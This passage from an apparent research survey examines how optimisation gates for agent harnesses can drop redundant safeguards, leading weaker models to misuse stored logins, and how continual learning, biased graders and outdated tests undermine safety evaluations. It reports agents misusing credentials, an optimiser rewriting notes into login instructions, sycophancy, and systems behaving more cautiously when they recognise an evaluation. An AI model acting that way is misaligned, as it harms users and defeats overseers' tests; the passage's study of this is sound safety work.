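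The 120-run audit kept every harness safe with DeepSeek, but it did not preserve the spare safeguards, which the weaker Qwen3-30B needed. Qwen3-30B depended mainly on the ownership labels. It misused a login in 2 of 200 runs with harnesses that kept the labels and at least one other safeguard, and in 89 of 200 runs with harnesses that had lost the labels.

The significance test did best because these deletions brought no real benefit, so few passed. It did much worse in a second environment, where an agent cleaned up entries on a simulated server. The safeguards there used up some of the agent's limited steps, and deleting them often raised its success rate. When one safeguard lowered the success rate by 15 percentage points, all six loops with 20-task batches kept their protection, and all six with 40-task batches lost it. The larger batch made the gate better at detecting the gain from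 deleting the safeguard. More test items therefore make this problem worse when the items measure only task success.

One of the three remedies So and colleagues propose is to keep safety text out of the proposer's reach. In four loops where a language model could edit everything except that text, the misuse rate was zero with DeepSeek and 1.9% with Qwen3-30B. But frozen text can lose its effect when the text around it changes. One harness from these loops gained a tip against extra account checks. In two of three optimisation runs, the prompt optimiser GEPA kept the safety rules word for word but rewrote the note template into an instruction to log in with the stored details. With Qwen3-30B, the two resulting harnesses misused logins in 2 and 5 of 40 runs, compared with none of 80 for the starting harness.

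Another remedy is the audit that removes each safeguard in turn and checks that the rest still prevent the harm. It took 30 extra runs per safeguard. In the server environment, it kept every loop protected but lowered task success by 35 points. It did not stop a language model from weakening a safeguard's wording. The third remedy is to repeat the harm audit whenever the model changes.

The experiments show how gates respond to such deletions, but not how often real optimisers propose them. The large effects also came from two weak models that solved only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks. With two stronger models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, the harnesses from the less strict gates caused only 2.5 points more misuse than those from the significance test. The danger is therefore clearest for a company that moves some of its work to a cheaper model. Hamm and Zhang accept the objection that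 none of their acceptance criteria would reject the deletion of a redundant safeguard, because it changes no score.

### Old text with a new model

Text that passed its tests with one model may do nothing for the next. Giampieri (2026), in *Cortex*, measured this with a tool that tests the skills and rules developers write for the coding agent Claude Code. He built a small software project with four conventions, such as reading the current time only through the project's own clock module. Cortex learned rules from a scripted developer's corrections while Claude Haiku 4.5 did the work. Giampieri then tested one of the resulting harnesses on new tasks with two models:

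| Model | Pass rate without the harness | Pass rate with it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.8% | 87.5% | 66.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 94.4% | 5.6 |

The gain with Sonnet 5 has a 95% interval from −2.8 to 13.9, so it may be zero. Sonnet 5, the stronger model, already followed most of the conventions. When Cortex removed the harness's four items one at a time, it found that Sonnet 5 could do without two of them, a rule about money calculations and a checklist for writing exporters. The evidence for dropping the money rule is good, since Sonnet 5 passed every new money task unaided, but it is weaker for the checklist, which may still have helped on new exporter tasks.

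These results show that old text can become useless, but not that it becomes harmful. As evidence of harm, Giampieri cites an experiment by Shepard and Albrecht in which guidance tuned for one model more than halved another model's success rate, though with only one run each. He also cites a harness that improved every other model its developers tried. A developer cannot tell in advance which will happen, so it is sensible to treat a change of model as a new candidate and rerun the full acceptance tests, even if the text is unchanged.

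Pruning the old text afterwards can also remove protections that the tests don't cover. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) gives the example of a skill for streaming video from a living-room camera. The skill explains how to operate the camera and requires the consent of every resident it affects. If the residents have already consented in every test task, a stronger model will pass all the tests without the skill, and a developer may delete it even though no test checked what the agent does when somebody refuses.

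Cortex never deletes an item that the agent did not receive during testing, because an instruction for a rare situation can look useless until that situation arises. This rule would not protect the consent requirement, because the agent receives it together with the operating instructions. To protect it, the developer needs a test in which a resident refuses consent.

### Tests that protect old mistakes

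A limit on regressions protects answers that match the test's answer key, including those that are no longer right. Suppose a support system scores 0.98 on 200 questions about a company's policies, and the company then changes 16 of the answers. An updated system that gets all 200 right under the new policies will score 0.92 with the old answer key. If the limit allows a drop of at most 0.05, it will block the update and keep the outdated system in use.

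A record anchor can also make a mistake permanent because, as Hamm and Zhang point out, it requires the system to keep every gain. Suppose OpenAI had applied a record anchor to user approval, with a tolerance of five points, and the sycophantic GPT-4o had raised approval by eight points. The gate would then have blocked a return to the earlier version.

Developers can correct a test without giving up the protection it provides by fixing the answer key, then running both the candidate and the anchor version on the corrected items. They need the anchor version itself because its stored score came from the old key. With a record anchor, they need every version that set a record.

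Someone still has to decide which tests are wrong, though software can find some of them. Cortex saves each task with the broken code, the fix and a script that checks the result. Before every round, it confirms that the script fails on the broken code and passes on the fixed code, and it sets aside any task whose script doesn't do both. But a script can pass this check and still enforce a convention that the team has abandoned. People can also disagree about whether a change is a regression. For example, a medical assistant that starts answering questions about overdoses may have lost a safeguard, or it may have stopped refusing to help nurses. The person responsible for the system's purpose should decide which tests are wrong and record the reason. The proposer should be excluded from the decision because it could retire any test that blocks its proposals.

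### Biased graders

The earlier limits on losses treat measurement error as luck, which averages out over enough items. A grader can also be wrong in a consistent direction. If its scores differ from the intended standard by at most β, Hamm and Zhang show that the limit for a start or record anchor grows by 2β:

true loss ≤ η + 2ε + 2β

The grader may underrate the anchor version by β and overrate the new one by the same amount. With a tolerance η of 0.05 and random errors ε of up to 0.03, a bias β of up to 0.04 raises the permitted loss from 0.11 to 0.19. Adding test items reduces ε but leaves β unchanged. If the grader is a language model with unknown bias, the formula gives no limit on the loss.

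A grader's bias cancels out if it affects both versions equally, but it distorts the comparison when an update changes the feature the grader is biased towards. For example, a judge biased towards long answers will overrate an update that makes answers longer. The GPT-4o release had a similar problem. Users' ratings can be biased towards agreeable answers, and OpenAI used them both as a training reward and as one of the measures in its trial with users. The trial was therefore poorly suited to detecting a fault that training on the same ratings had encouraged.

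Grading programs avoid some of these biases, and both Cortex and the misuse experiments rely on such programs, but they can contain mistakes. The third safeguard requires an account check, which So and colleagues' misuse detector counted as misuse if the agent had used the wrong login. Without that error, the third safeguard would also have been enough on its own, giving the starting harness a depth of three. For tasks that no program can grade, a developer can have people regrade a sample of outputs from both versions to estimate how much the judge's bias differs between them.

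### Missing tests and the cost of rerunning them

Many systems have no tests of their old tasks because nobody saved any. Cortex turns a working session into a test when the session fixed something broken. Most sessions produce no test, so the collection grows slowly and covers only the kinds of work that went wrong.

Testing costs more as the collection of tasks grows. A full comparison in Cortex requires six attempts at each task, three with the change and three without it, which came to 156 attempts for the 26 tasks in Giampieri's project. Across four runs, testing cost between $33 and $129 per run, while the working sessions cost $10 to $12. If every edit adds one task to the collection, the hundredth edit needs 600 attempts, and the first hundred edits need 30,300 in total, or about $4,500 at 15 cents per attempt.

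Developers can save money by testing a candidate on a few tasks first, but the choice of tasks affects whether the test can detect harm. Cortex's first round uses tasks that the current harness sometimes fails, because those can reveal an improvement, but harm shows up only on tasks that the agent could pass before. Giampieri submitted three deliberately harmful rules, and Cortex reached no verdict on any of them, even though one broke a task that had been passing. Cortex did not adopt the rules, but the experiment gives no evidence that it can detect harm.

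Another way to reduce testing is to score each edit and run full tests only on suspicious ones. Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026), in *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, convert a skill file into a list of numbers before and after an edit, and use the difference to estimate whether the edit makes the agent more likely to seek sensitive data. On 68 edits, the method got the direction right 91.2% of the time. Keyword rules were right 63.2% of the time, and GPT-5.4 was right on all 68. The researchers wrote the edits to change this one trait clearly, so subtle changes would probably be harder to detect. The score is also based on the skill file's text, not on what an agent does after reading it.

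Predicting whether an edit will help is less promising. In Giampieri's data, a model's judgement of relevance would have screened out three candidates that Cortex later rejected, but also six that it kept.

### Which problems are worse for text updates

Rerunning tests adds proportionally more to the cost of a text update than to the cost of training new weights, which is already expensive. Writing a new rule takes a minute and costs almost nothing, so testing makes up nearly the whole cost of the update. That cost can recur often, because an agent may edit its own notes after every session.

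Missing tests are also a bigger problem for text instructions than for weight updates, because weight updates often come from companies that maintain test suites, whereas anyone who uses an agent can change its instructions.

Changing the model is also riskier for a prompt than for a LoRA adapter. An adapter fits the matrices of one model, so a developer who moves to a model with a different structure has to train and test a new one. The developer can reuse a prompt unchanged with any model, and nothing forces them to test it again. Its safeguards may then go untested on the new model, including any whose backups an optimiser has deleted.

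Biased graders and outdated answer keys affect both kinds of update in much the same way. Unmeasured behaviour is probably a greater danger when an update changes weights, because a reviewer who reads an edited rule may spot a problem that no test covers.

### Evaluations made before release

Evaluators who test a system's safety before release assume that users will get the version they tested. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains how learning undermines this assumption. Suppose a coding assistant refuses a request, and the user replies that they are a security professional who needs the answer for legitimate testing. Most people who say this are telling the truth, and they are happier if the assistant then helps. An assistant that learns from user satisfaction will gradually refuse less, without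 anyone attacking it. After six months, the original report no longer accurately describes when the assistant refuses.

That argument concerns weight updates and excludes memory and retrieved documents, on the grounds that developers can delete harmful text. But someone has to find the text first. The misuse experiments also show that edits to a harness can make an earlier safety result obsolete.

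The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* extends the concern to agents with long memories. Until now, developers have been able to do safety training and testing after a model has learned everything else. Continual learning removes this "last-mover advantage". Evaluators can test a model in thousands of artificial situations, but they would struggle to imitate a memory in which months of experiences have built on one another. The essay presents readable updates of limited size as more promising, because evaluators can inspect the text and the system stays closer to the version they tested.

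Regulation has a similar gap. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes a hypothetical model that passes an audit of its ability to help build a bioweapon, then gains relevant skills through work in a pharmaceutical company. A rule that applies only when the model first goes on the market might not cover those new skills.

These examples support repeated evaluation. Leshin and colleagues argue that evaluators must reassess an agent's trustworthiness as its files change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring a new evaluation whenever a system has moved too far from the version that evaluators approved. Like a start anchor, this rule has to measure the total distance from the approved version, because permitted changes can add up, as they did in the experiment with STABLE. Even a correct measure of distance would only indicate when to test,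 since a small change can remove an important refusal. Logs of what the system learned would help evaluators decide what to test.

Regularly repeating a thorough audit would take a lot of resources. It could also teach the system to pass the audit, if the system learns from the evaluators' sessions. Developers can keep those sessions out of its training data and memory, but the system could still learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions typical of evaluations and behave more cautiously when asked them than it does with ordinary users.
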